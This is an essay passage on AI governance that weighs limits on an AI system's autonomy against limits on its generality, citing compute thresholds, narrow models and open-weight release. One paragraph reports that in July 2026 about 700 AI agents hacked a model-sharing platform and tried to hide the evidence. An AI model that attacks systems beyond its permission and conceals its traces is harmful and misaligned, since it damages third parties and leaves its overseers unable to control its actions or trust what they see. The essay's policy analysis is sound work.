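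Limits aimed at AGI can easily miss narrow systems. Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from a huge range of organisms, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, which is about 1/500 of Aguirre's cap and below his reporting threshold. Under his proposal, a passive virology model would normally need no approval before training, although he says an expert one should probably face stricter rules. Governments therefore need separate rules for dangerous subjects, whether or not they also limit generality.

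### Limiting autonomy or limiting generality

The best argument for limiting autonomy is that people can keep the benefits of a general model while controlling what it does. A doctor can ask about a rare combination of diseases without finding a tool built for it. The hospital can let the model draft letters freely, require approval for prescriptions, and change either rule as evidence accumulates. Limits enforced by software outside the model can work even when the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it. Organisations are already willing to limit autonomy, so a law requiring it would meet less resistance than a law against general models.

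Such limits matter most for systems that might act against their operators' wishes. BNN Bloomberg reported that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide the evidence. The same model couldn't have carried out the attack if it had only been able to answer questions. But the incident suggests that limits on autonomy have to withstand capable systems that look for ways around them.

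The main weakness of these limits is that people can easily remove them. A manager may drop an approval step to save time, and someone who steals a model can connect it to anything. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that can't easily be made autonomous. A system that only gives advice can also influence events by persuading the people it advises.

Limits on generality hold up better against such failures because a system can't use abilities it never had. A face-recognition model can only compare faces, even if someone steals it or connects it to the internet by mistake. The owner of a narrow system can also let it act without approval when speed matters, as navies do with the Phalanx gun, because there are only a few things it could do wrong. These limits are the strongest reason to pay for a narrow system even when a restricted general model is equally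 accurate.

Narrowness offers much weaker protection when a developer tries to achieve it by removing abilities from a general model, as Moonshot's limited success in removing hacking skills showed. A separate narrow model avoids this problem but is less useful for unforeseen tasks, and most buyers have shown little willingness to accept that tradeoff for the sake of control.

For a bank or hospital, limits on autonomy will usually be the better choice, since the organisation controls the permissions and can check that they stay in place. They are much less suitable for an open-weight model, because the developer can't control the permissions after release. Limiting what an open-weight model is capable of is more reliable, but the developer has to do it before release, and customers who want the most capable model have little reason to demand it.
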